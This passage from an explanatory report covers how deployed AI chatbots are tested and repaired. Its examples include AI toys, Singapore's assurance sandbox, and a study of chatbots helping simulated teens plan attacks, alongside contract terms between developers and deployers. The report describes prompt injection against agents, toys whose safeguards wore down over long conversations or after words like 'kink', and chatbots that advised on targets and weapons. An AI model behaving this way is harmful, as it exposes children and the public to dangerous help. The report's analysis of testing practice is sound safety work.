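OpenAI ran these tests without the product's filters, and, as with its other challenging prompts, the results don't give failure rates for ordinary use. They show that a live service can lose some of its earlier gains. The May update did much better than its predecessor on sexual content and gore, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on both than the June update. OpenAI used an extra safeguard outside the model to block graphic sexual content and added further restrictions for users it believed to be under 18.

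The most worrying change was a statistically significant rise in the share of bad replies about self-harm, from 3.3% to 9.9%, in the test with simulated users. In that test, another program plays a person in distress and adapts to each reply. There was almost no change in the simpler test, which uses prepared conversations.

OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live trial than to a warning from another test, but this time it had looked for bad replies and not just asked whether users were happy.

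That makes the decision easier to defend, but a live trial can easily miss a change in something rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad reply about self-harm, and an update triples that rate. In a trial of 10,000 conversations, the company would expect three bad replies instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI gave no sample size with its finding, so readers can't judge whether the trial was large enough.

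### Judging a repair from the firm's own account

Companies choose which repairs to write about. OpenAI's repairs of the two flaws CAISI found may have been typical of its response times, or among the quickest it made that year. Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI withheld details of the prompt injections that testers found in ChatGPT Agent so that attackers couldn't copy them. But a company could publish the number of faults, their severity and how long each repair took without explaining how the attacks worked.

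Repair times also depend on when counting starts. OpenAI's "one business day" is the time from CAISI's report to the fix. For GPT-4o, we know when the fault reached users, so we can also count how long they were exposed to it. Users care more about the length of exposure, since a flaw fixed within a day of being reported may have been live for months.

Without a comparison group, developers also have difficulty telling which repair worked. OpenAI's Atlas update included both a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it, so even a fall in successful attacks would not have shown how much each contributed. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult type of prompt injection, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but the two models differ in far more than their training against GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained target models against a fixed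 attacker, a fixed attacker that could rehearse, and one that kept learning. The target that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant.

A firm can't always create a comparison group among its customers. The pharmacy shouldn't leave half its branches with a chatbot that doubles doses just to measure the benefit of a repair. But it could keep a private copy of the faulty version and test it on the same questions as the repaired version.

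Side effects often get less attention than the main result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder legitimate users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Without knowing how many of the extra blocks were mistakes, we can't tell how much of the tenfold increase is an improvement.

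The same document comes closer than most to giving failure rates for ordinary use. OpenAI replayed recent conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol before its July launch and forecast that bad replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%, while forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The forecasts cover the model without its outside safeguards. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had since changed its method. It said it would prioritize such checks for future reports.

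## What outside testers found in other firms' services

Developers choose what to publish about their own tests, so outsiders' findings are a useful check. Some outside testers work at the deployer's invitation, as the government teams that attacked ChatGPT Agent did. Others buy the product or open an account like any customer and publish what they find.

| | Invited testers | Uninvited testers |
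|---|---|---|
| Access | May see the system prompt, documents and logs | Usually see only what a customer sees |
| Independence | The deployer agrees to the test and may pay for it | They choose the product and the questions, but may be campaigning against it |
| Follow-up | Can report faults straight to the engineers, but the results may stay private | Rely mostly on publicity, and can test the product again after a repair |

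### Seventeen services in Singapore

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a pilot to learn how firms test real AI applications. By May, it had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out five ground rules:

1. The application had to use at least one large language model, or a model that handles other media as well as text.
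2. It had to be live or intended to go live.
3. The exercise had to test the technology, and not just whether the firm followed the right procedures.
4. The testers had to examine the whole application, and not just the model underneath.
5. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Most of the pilot's 17 applications were unlike the pharmacy's chatbot. Twelve served the deployers' own staff, and only five served outside users, who are often less able to spot a wrong answer. A person checked or controlled the process in 12 of the 17.

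The participants found it hard to decide what to test. The AI Verify Foundation reports that deployers were most interested in accuracy and robustness, the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made sets of questions, except to look for harmful content in applications with outside users. Most wrote questions for the specific use, and many added red-teaming or simulated users to cover unusual cases. People and language models did most of the grading, and many participants warned that model graders needed extra controls.

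The Foundation also recommends checking the steps between the question and the answer. At the pharmacy, a tester who saw only "10 ml" would have needed to know which syrup the father had to judge the answer. A tester who could also see the retrieved leaflet might have noticed that the search software had chosen a strength without asking. Outsiders can rarely see these steps unless the deployer gives them access.

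The pilot collected practitioners' experience and was not a controlled experiment. It shows how these firms tested their applications, but not whether their tailored questions found more faults than a standard set would have.

### The Sandbox cases

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to be the pilot's 17 plus 13 newer cases.

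In one of the newer cases, Dynamo AI tested a customer support chatbot for Fourtitude.asia. The chatbot works in several languages and, like the pharmacy's, searches a document collection before it answers. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) lists two groups of risks that the firms tested:

- The general risks were made-up answers, disclosure of private data, undesirable content and attacks through specially written prompts.
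- The local risks were offensive or improper replies about religion, royalty, politics and race.

The firms concluded that a deployer has to adapt the filters on both questions and answers to its own service, rather than copy them from another. A standard filter might well let through a polite but unacceptable remark about a royal family, while one that blocked every mention of royalty would also refuse acceptable requests.

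In a case closer to the pharmacy's, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses. Doctors are better placed than the father to question a strange dose, but an accurate quotation from the wrong guideline could still mislead them. A test of this service should therefore check both that the chatbot found the right guideline and that it copied the dose correctly.

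The language of a test can matter as much as its topic. Vulcan tested an internal chatbot for Kasikorn Business Technology Group in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. If the testers had used only standard Thai and English, they would have missed any fault that appeared only in the mixture or in romanized Thai.

Readers can learn more from these cases about how to test than about how safe the services were. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that participants must publish limited details, such as the application's design, the tests, the pass marks and the practical difficulties, but not the results, which stay private unless the deployer and tester agree to share them. Confidentiality probably makes firms more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a fix lowered the failure rate.

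The testers are also less independent than the ground rules suggest. The deployer may pay the testing firm, and the Foundation says that testers may use the Sandbox to win business. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client. Regulators can observe unless the deployer refuses to involve them, and the programme gives no certificate.

### Common tests, accredited testers and AI agents

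IMDA's Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists the four risks the kit first covered: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks. The Foundation offers open-source software for running some of the tests. Sandbox participants can leave out parts of the kit, but IMDA asks them to explain why those parts were not relevant.

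The pharmacy's error doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The chatbot did not make up "10 ml", so its answer would have passed a test that compared it with the retrieved leaflet. The Sandbox's guidance separately lists risks that depend on the use, including effects on safety and health, which would give the testers a reason to look for wrong doses.

Pilot participants also wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same verdict on the same system, and a scheme to accredit testing firms. Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. It will assess testers' competence, so hiring an accredited firm won't certify a deployer's service. Six firms had already shown interest, and five of them had tested applications in the Sandbox's latest group.

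A deployer could use standard tests to track progress between versions, but it would still need people who work differently to look for new problems.

Singapore has also tried AI agents as testers. Starting in August 2025, three government agencies and Google spent about four months studying agents that operate a computer much as a person does. *AI Agents* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes three uses.

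In the first, an agent checked government websites and identified the inactive pages, filler text and incorrect web addresses that staff had planted there. This is a good way to assess a tester, because the staff know what there is to find. The pharmacy could do the same by putting a few mislabelled leaflets into a private copy of its service and counting how many the testers notice.

Agents also ran safety tests on chatbots in various languages and formats. The agency says they could do this reliably and with much less manual work, but that the process was "not entirely error free". Its summary gives no error rate, so a deployer can't tell how many verdicts a person should recheck. Google also supplies AI agents, which is a reason to want confirmation from someone with no stake in the result.

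The remaining trial used an agent to guide people through applications for social assistance. The agencies identified prompt injection as a leading security risk because it could even make an agent run an attacker's code. An agent that tests chatbots may face this risk too, because it reads their replies. The agencies suggest that a person should approve high-risk actions in advance but can review lower-risk, reversible actions afterwards.

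### FoloToy's teddy bear

For a 2025 report, researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys that use AI chatbots to talk with children, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The researchers didn't need the toymakers' permission to test the toys.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) found that the toys' safeguards varied and sometimes broke down completely. Some toys told the researchers where to find matches or knives. One toy, Kumma, discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not mentioned. Combs (2025) reports that some of Kumma's explicit conversations lasted more than ten minutes.

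The researchers got sexual content from Kumma, an AI toy bear, without sophisticated attacks. In The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, R.J. Cross of PIRG says they asked the bear where to find a match, and it suggested dating apps. When they asked it to explain, it listed several, including one for people with sexual fetishes. The word "kink" then led it to introduce more sexual content.

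The faults appeared with models from two developers. Customers could choose which model ran the bear, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations took place with GPT-4o. In other tests, with a model from Mistral, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches and how to light the matches. OpenAI could cut off access to its own model, but that would not have fixed the bear's behaviour with Mistral's.

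PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules on protecting minors. Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, dates the suspension to the next day, while OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) puts it early the following week. FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was carrying out a safety audit.

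FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes a Monday announcement, apparently on 24 November, that the company was gradually resuming sales after "a full week" of review and testing. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, dates the return to that Friday. Monday looks more likely, because Malay Mail (2025) reports that the bear was on sale at its old price on FoloToy's website on the Thursday.

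In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy says it strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content, narrowed the topics the toy would discuss and updated the safeguards on its servers. Users can't change these protections. Because they run on FoloToy's servers, the company could probably update bears already in children's homes without recalling them. FoloToy describes the pause as voluntary rather than a regulatory requirement, though it lost access to OpenAI's models at about the same time.

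In January 2026, FoloToy's chief executive said that the company had changed the model and added a much larger vocabulary to its filters, according to La Teja's *Juguetes con inteligencia artificial bajo la lupa*. He said the bear would now refuse an inappropriate question or say that it didn't know the answer.

### Which model the repaired bear used

It is surprisingly hard to establish which model answered children after the bear returned:

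| Date | Source of the information | Model or platform |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 November 2025 | FoloToy's website, according to Gizmodo | GPT-4o |
| Late November | Options in FoloToy's customer portal, according to Landymore | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, among others |
| 27 November | FoloToy's website | A chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance |
| 12 December | Harding | GPT-4o mini |
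| January 2026 | FoloToy's chief executive, according to La Teja | GPT-5, replacing GPT-4o |

Several of these accounts could be true at once, because customers could choose between models and FoloToy may have changed the default. Some of the website's text may also have been out of date. Landymore asked both companies whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, and neither replied. FoloToy later said its toys don't rely on any single model supplier by default.

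The uncertainty limits what a retest can show. A bear that behaves well with GPT-5.1 may behave differently with another model, even if FoloToy's own filters stay the same. FoloToy therefore needs to test every model it lets parents choose.

### Retests of the toys

PIRG retested Kumma. Harding reports that on 12 December 2025, less than three weeks after the toy went back on sale, PIRG announced that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. FoloToy says that PIRG described the bear as "better behaved", and the company calls this external validation of its repairs.

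This is good evidence that FoloToy fixed at least some of the faults PIRG had reported. But the company already knew about matches and kinks, so this part of the retest was more like a regression test than a held-out one. It also can't show whether the new model or the new safeguards caused the improvement.

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* lists Kumma among those that had improved. This is more reassuring than the first retest because the improvement had apparently lasted a year. The Miko 3 robot, another of the 2025 toys, had also improved. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* adds that Miko no longer discouraged a user from leaving, and that parents could now turn off its chatbot and keep the games and stories.

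The Alilo Smart AI Bunny did not improve enough after PIRG published a video in December 2025 of the toy discussing the meaning of "kink". In 2026, it again gave researchers sexually explicit information and suggested where to find dangerous household objects.

OpenAI may have had less influence over Alilo than over FoloToy, because a developer can't easily suspend a customer without knowing who it is. Alilo advertised its toy as using GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no traffic from Alilo's web domain. By March 2026, PIRG was also investigating the AI developers. Futurism reports that PIRG concluded leading AI companies did little to police how paying customers used their models.

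The 2026 tests also showed that a short test can give the wrong verdict. The Alilo bunny and another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, at first treated the researcher as a child but stopped doing so as the conversation continued. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, so a tester who stopped after ten minutes might have passed both. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the panda eventually gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house.

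Switching the panda off and on didn't restore its safeguards. It kept earlier conversations in memory and could resume one a month later. If an adult or older sibling led it into an unsuitable subject, a younger child might therefore encounter that subject later. Testers of any service with a long memory need to check how one conversation affects the next, not just start each test with a fresh account.

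Some of the strongest follow-up came from retailers. KERO reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, says Amazon removed dozens of toys identified in tests by PIRG and NBC News. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Pressure also came from more than 150 organisations and experts, who had asked Amazon and eBay to remove such toys.

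These toys were removed as a category, without a separate judgment on each one. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, listed Miko among the eight brands affected, although PIRG had just reported a marked improvement in Miko's robot. Removing a whole category lets a shop act quickly, but a toymaker has less reason to repair its product if the repaired version is removed too. Amazon's approval process could restore that incentive if it includes an independent retest. Fairplay says it is still unclear how the process will work.

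### Ten chatbots and 18 planned attacks

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested services that many more people use. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried to get ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, to help them plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, among them school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

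The researchers used one account in the United States and one in Ireland, and gathered more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. They based the scenarios on the kinds of attack seen in the United States and the European Union. The supposed users also showed signs of interest in violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The chatbots therefore received more than an innocent question about a rifle or a building.

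*'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten services gave help with planning an attack, such as advice on targets or weapons, in more than half of their responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most requests, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of an attack.

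Because the researchers gave all ten services the same kinds of scenario and two usually refused, the other eight can't easily argue that the requests were impossible to recognise. The results don't show whether the two stricter services would also refuse to help with a school project about an assassination or a hunter's question about rifles.

If the responses were evenly divided, each chatbot gave about 70 of them. A chatbot that helped in half of 70 independent tests could have a true rate from about 38% to 62% on such questions. The uncertainty is probably greater, because replies to the same scenario are likely to be similar. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too wide to be chance, but small differences between services in the middle may be.

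The results were also at least two months old when CCDH and CNN published them on 11 March 2026. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot in that time, so the study may describe a version that was no longer available. If a company says it has fixed the problem, the researchers could repeat the 18 scenarios and add new ones it has not seen.

### Whether testers' questions are realistic

FoloToy's chief executive objected that PIRG had used words a child would not say. This is partly true. Cross herself said that getting past the safeguards of the worst toys in 2026 took extended questioning. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* notes that another toy's graphic descriptions of atrocities came out in tests by adults, not in a verified incident with a three-year-old.

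The objection is right about how often these failures happen. OpenAI's comparison with live traffic showed that hand-picked prompts can make a failure look far more common than it is, so PIRG's finding that two of seven toys gave explicit answers doesn't mean that two in seven children will hear them.

Results also depend on what the testers count as a failure. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, put more than 600 prompts to five popular AI toys, and all five failed its checks. Its researchers reported dangerous advice and toys that claimed to love the user or promised to keep secrets. A parent may reasonably worry about both, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which problem a toy has.

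PIRG makes a good case that children could end up in such conversations. "Where can I find a match?" is an ordinary question, and Kumma first moved towards sexual material because it misunderstood what was said. PIRG also points out that children pick up unsuitable words from older siblings or at school. With a toy like the panda, a child may also hear a harmful answer in a conversation that someone else started.

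Even a rare failure can reach many children. Suppose 10,000 children each have one conversation a day with the same toy, and in one conversation out of 100,000 the toy tells a child where to find a dangerous object. That would happen about 37 times a year. Most of those children would probably come to no harm, but a toymaker would struggle to defend even one injury after a tester had shown it the fault.

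The lack of verified incidents is only weak evidence of safety. A three-year-old is unlikely to report a bad answer, and a parent in another room may never hear it.

The objection is less relevant to the violent scenarios, because CCDH and CNN set out to imitate a rare and dangerous kind of user. The more important question is how much the chatbots' help would add to what that user could find with a search engine. A count of helpful replies doesn't measure this, so people with experience of preventing attacks would have to compare the replies with material that is already easy to find.

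Outside testers don't see enough conversations to measure how often a failure happens, but the companies that process the conversations often do. After a report like PIRG's, a toymaker could search a sample of recent conversations for similar replies, within the privacy rules for children's data, and publish how many it found and how many conversations it checked.

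## How contracts and technical control divide the work

After someone finds a fault, one of the firms behind the service has to repair it. The developer's standard business terms assign some of this work in advance, mostly to the deployer. But the deployer can't always make the repair, because it may not control the part of the service that failed.

### What three developers ask of deployers

A deployer that rents a model usually has to accept at least a main agreement and a usage policy. The main agreement, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, covers payment, liability and how either side can end the arrangement. The usage policy, such as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), lists forbidden uses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for firms that build on its Gemini models, contain both kinds of rules.

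| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | The customer alone must judge whether answers are accurate and suitable | The customer must judge whether answers suit the use and where a person should review them | The customer must choose suitable safety settings and factuality tools |
| Medical use | Not for diagnosis or treatment; tailored advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional's involvement | High-risk uses aimed at consumers need human oversight and a notice that AI is involved | No medical advice or use in clinical practice |
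| Monitoring | OpenAI looks for breaches of its policies | Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for breaches of its policy | Software looks for abuse, and Google may log suspicious prompts |
| Legal claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

Some of the OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's main agreement, which it replaced in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes several clauses of the new version in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026). The clauses on excluded damages and on leaving after an update match the old ones.

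The pharmacy's dosage feature could break these rules even when its answers are correct. Google's ban on medical advice probably covers it. It could also break OpenAI's policy if telling a father how much syrup to give his daughter is tailored advice that requires a licence, because a pharmacist who reads a sample of conversations afterwards may not be involved enough. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says its extra requirements for high-risk uses apply to answers meant for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists medical recommendations among the high-risk uses.

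Anthropic also requires deployers to warn users to check factual claims independently. Such a warning might have helped the father, because the leaflet in his box gave the right figure. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't want to look through a leaflet, so a warning is a weak substitute for a correct answer.

OpenAI's rules may also restrict the testing they make necessary. The policy that takes effect on 20 November 2026 forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which it doesn't define, and attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards. A pharmacist who asks her own firm's chatbot about syrup is plainly checking its answers, but a red-teamer who tries hundreds of jailbreaks from the same account may look like an attacker. The chain should get written permission before testing starts.

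### Monitoring, suspension and the cost of a claim

Developers monitor their customers' traffic mainly to catch abuse. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes automatic classifiers that look for policy violations, with prompt logging when suspicious activity needs investigation. Like the standard filters, these classifiers aren't designed to flag "10 ml", so the chain can't assume that the developer is checking its doses.

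OpenAI and Anthropic can both suspend a deployer that breaks their rules or when there is a security threat. Anthropic can also suspend one if a supplier cuts Anthropic off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to keep an emergency suspension narrow. Suspension can stop a harmful service quickly, as it did with FoloToy's bear, but it also stops the service's useful answers. The pharmacy therefore needs a fallback, such as a pharmacist's phone number or a second model that it has already tested.

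An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of someone else's legal claim. The developers' indemnities mostly concern intellectual property, such as a claim that the model copied a photographer's work, and wouldn't cover the daughter's injury. Google Cloud describes its indemnity this way and expects customers to follow responsible AI practices. Its list of covered services includes only generally available versions of models, so a deployer using a preview version may have no cover.

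Deployers can lose this protection by changing the service. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters or safety features. It also doesn't apply if the customer altered the output or combined it with another firm's product. Anthropic has similar exclusions for altered outputs, combined products and the customer's own data. These rules give a deployer a financial reason to keep the supplied filters on, but only for claims about copying.

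In return, the deployer promises to cover some claims against the developer. OpenAI's customers must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to their applications. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their data or to a breach of its usage rules, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. If the father sued the developer over the leaflet mix-up, the chain might have to pay for the developer's defence as well as its own.

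Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the chain pays the developer £2,000 a month and a faulty model costs the chain £500,000, it can normally recover no more than £24,000. The terms also exclude lost profits. The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so it doesn't cap the chain's promise to cover claims against the developer. These clauses divide costs between the two firms, but they can't by themselves take away the father's legal rights.

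### Tracing the wrong dose

The pharmacy's team suspected three faults after the father's call. The chain and the developer differ in how much they could know and do about each one:

| | Two syrups filed under one name | Prompt encourages answers before questions | Model confuses teaspoons and tablespoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have foreseen it | The chain's pharmacists, who know the syrup comes in two strengths | The chain, by testing incomplete questions; the developer, by testing how the model handles instructions to be brief | The developer, by testing unit conversions; the chain, by testing doses |
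| Who can see it in the logs | The chain, if it saves the leaflet with each reply | The chain | The chain; the developer, if it can review the conversations |
| Who can repair it fastest | The chain | The chain | The chain can block unsafe doses, but only the developer can retrain the model |
| Who can check other services | Anyone who supplies the same leaflet library to other firms | The developer, by testing the model with similar prompts | The developer |

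The chain can make the fastest repair in every column, even when the model is at fault. It can switch off dosage answers within minutes and add a fixed dose limit soon afterwards. But the dose limit does not correct the model's mistake, and other pharmacies that rent the model may not have such a limit.

Neither firm could have found the double dose from its logs alone, because the logs don't record which bottle the father had at home. The chain could have searched its logs for dosage answers about products sold in several strengths, but it confirmed the harm only because the father called.

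The developer may have received the leaflet text too, but its staff may not have been free to study it. OpenAI says that it uses customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and that it won't use the content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. This protects the pharmacy's customers, but it may also prevent errors in their conversations from ever reaching the people who train the next model.

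An ordinary error that comes from a shared model can affect many services, and Wang and colleagues note that an attack based on a general technique can also work against many products. Yet the reporting duties in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms mainly concern compromised accounts and attacks. They don't require a deployer to report a harmful answer or a developer to warn other deployers about it, so the chain could repair its chatbot without ever telling the developer.

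### What each firm doesn't know or control

The chain can't look inside the model to see why it confuses two kinds of spoon, or retrain it to stop, because developers keep their models' weights private and all three developers' terms forbid reverse engineering. The chain can still test the model from outside and put filters around it. It depends on the developer for anything deeper, and OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement that its services would broadly match their documentation, but that would help the chain only if the documentation covered this kind of mistake.

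The developer, by contrast, knows the model but may not know where a deployer will use it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that helps novelists might reasonably write about crimes that a children's maths tutor should avoid. Testing the model alone can't establish which behaviour is right.

OpenAI once tried to learn more about each use before launch. The history at the end of its usage policies shows that it had an app review process in 2022. That October it stopped making firms wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, saying it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. The policy for November 2026 brings back prior approval for firms that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for those that only build a feature on one. Reviewing every pharmacy chatbot would be slow and expensive,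 but without review OpenAI may first learn about a risky use from a complaint.

The developer is often further still from the service's users. Under the business agreement of xAI, which makes the Grok models, xAI has no direct contract with the deployer's users, and the deployer is responsible to xAI for each of them (xAI, 2025). A user who receives a bad answer will therefore normally complain to the deployer, which decides whether to pass the complaint on.

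A change of model can also invalidate the deployer's earlier tests. Suppose the new version writes more fluent answers but asks fewer questions before giving a dose. It could score better on the developer's general tests and still be more dangerous for the pharmacy. The chain would have to restart its count of 300 clean tests.

OpenAI promises notice if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice. An update that makes the model better overall but worse at dosage might not require notice, and even when notice is given, the customer has no right to keep the old model. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each answer, 300 tests take 15 hours. The pharmacy chain could finish in five business days, but only if its test questions and pharmacist are ready when the notice arrives.

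Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of changes to its prices and most changes to its terms, but its main terms set no notice period for a change of model. Anthropic can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A firm that relies on one model needs to know how long it would take to test and launch a replacement.

### Practical ways to share the work

The simplest protection against an unexpected change is a fixed model version. The developer names each version and keeps it unchanged, and the deployer moves to a new one only after running its tests. A fixed version keeps its faults, and the developer will eventually retire it. The pharmacy should check exactly what the developer promises to keep unchanged, since the developer could change the filters around the model while keeping the model the same.

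Advance access lets the deployer test the next version before customers use it. The chain would connect a private copy of its chatbot to the new model, rerun its regression tests and have the second pharmacist write new questions. It shouldn't let customers use the trial version. OpenAI excludes early-access services from its indemnities, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred customers from using preview services in live products.

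Shared test sets would give the developer some of the knowledge it lacks. The chain could supply 200 dosage questions with answers that a pharmacist has checked, and the developer could run them on each new model before release. A developer that serves several pharmacies could combine their questions and find weaknesses that none of them had tested for. The chain should keep another set private, in case the developer trains on the shared questions.

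The chain should agree in writing how the developer may use the questions. Anthropic promises not to train on customer content, but it may use any feedback a customer gives. The chain also has to be careful about training its own filter on the rented model's replies. OpenAI forbids customers from using its outputs to train substitutes for its models or services. A small filter that spots missing strengths is probably not a substitute for a chatbot, but the chain would be wise to ask first.

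Each firm also needs a named person to handle incidents. OpenAI sends notices about reduced functionality to the email address on the customer's account. If that address belongs to a contractor who has left, the warning may not reach anyone at the pharmacy. The two firms should exchange the names of people who can act at any hour, and agree which failures are urgent and how soon each must reply. The chain's report should include the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved leaflet and the full conversation, with personal details removed, so that the developer can reproduce the mistake without having to ask for them.

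Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's terms include any of these arrangements as a standard right. Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign, so a large chain may be able to negotiate for these arrangements. A single shop has much less bargaining power, although its customers can suffer the same injuries.

### How engineers see their part of the chain

Researchers had described much of this problem before most shops had chatbots. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that several firms often produce an automated system together, and none of them controls the whole. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see what others in the supply chain are doing. The pharmacy can see its developer, but perhaps not the companies that labelled the developer's training data. The developer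 may see the pharmacy's account clearly but not the father. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it explains how responsibility can get lost but doesn't measure how often this happens.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or job. Software engineers usually divide a system into modules so that each team can work without understanding the rest of the system. Widder and Nafus found that this practice also made it easy to regard possible harms as the concern of whoever came earlier or later in the supply chain.

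A sample of 27 is too small to show how common this attitude is, but it suggests why a table of duties may not be enough. An engineer who adds a search tool to the pharmacy's chatbot may assume that the developer has tested the model on doses, while the developer's staff may assume that a pharmacy will check anything medical. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave the dosage answers untested. The chain can avoid this by giving one person the job of testing the complete service and the authority to stop its release.

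### Singapore's frameworks

The Singapore government's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) proposes dividing responsibility according to the control each party has over its part of the system. It compares this with cloud computing, where the supplier and the customer each secure different layers. It states that this division will leave gaps, and discusses indemnities and insurance as ways to cover some of them.

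Under a separate framework for AI agents, firms should limit an agent's powers and access before they deploy it, and decide which steps need a person's approval. For example, if the pharmacy let its chatbot order stock, the pharmacy could cap the value of each order and require a pharmacist to approve any order for controlled medicine.

According to AI Verify Foundation, the May 2026 update to the agent framework added new best practices and case studies from firms including PwC, Workday and Tencent. Singapore also released a legal working group's discussion paper on responsibility for what agents do, and a case study that applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The case studies should help firms turn general advice into specific controls. They don't show that firms following the framework have fewer failures, which would require comparing them with similar firms that don't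 follow it.

Developers' terms for agents put much of the responsibility on the person or firm that uses them. OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf and for suitable oversight. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) reports that Google extended its restrictions on high-risk uses to cover agents explicitly in October 2026. Users can reasonably be expected to set a spending limit, but they can do little about a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. If responsibility were based on control, the developer would be responsible for that kind of fault.

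### Who should carry most of the duties

The standard terms hold the deployer responsible first, and there is a good case for this. The pharmacy chose to offer dosage advice and benefits from it. It knows its customers, employs pharmacists, and can test the complete service and switch it off. If it could blame the developer for every error, it would have less reason to test the service or switch it off.

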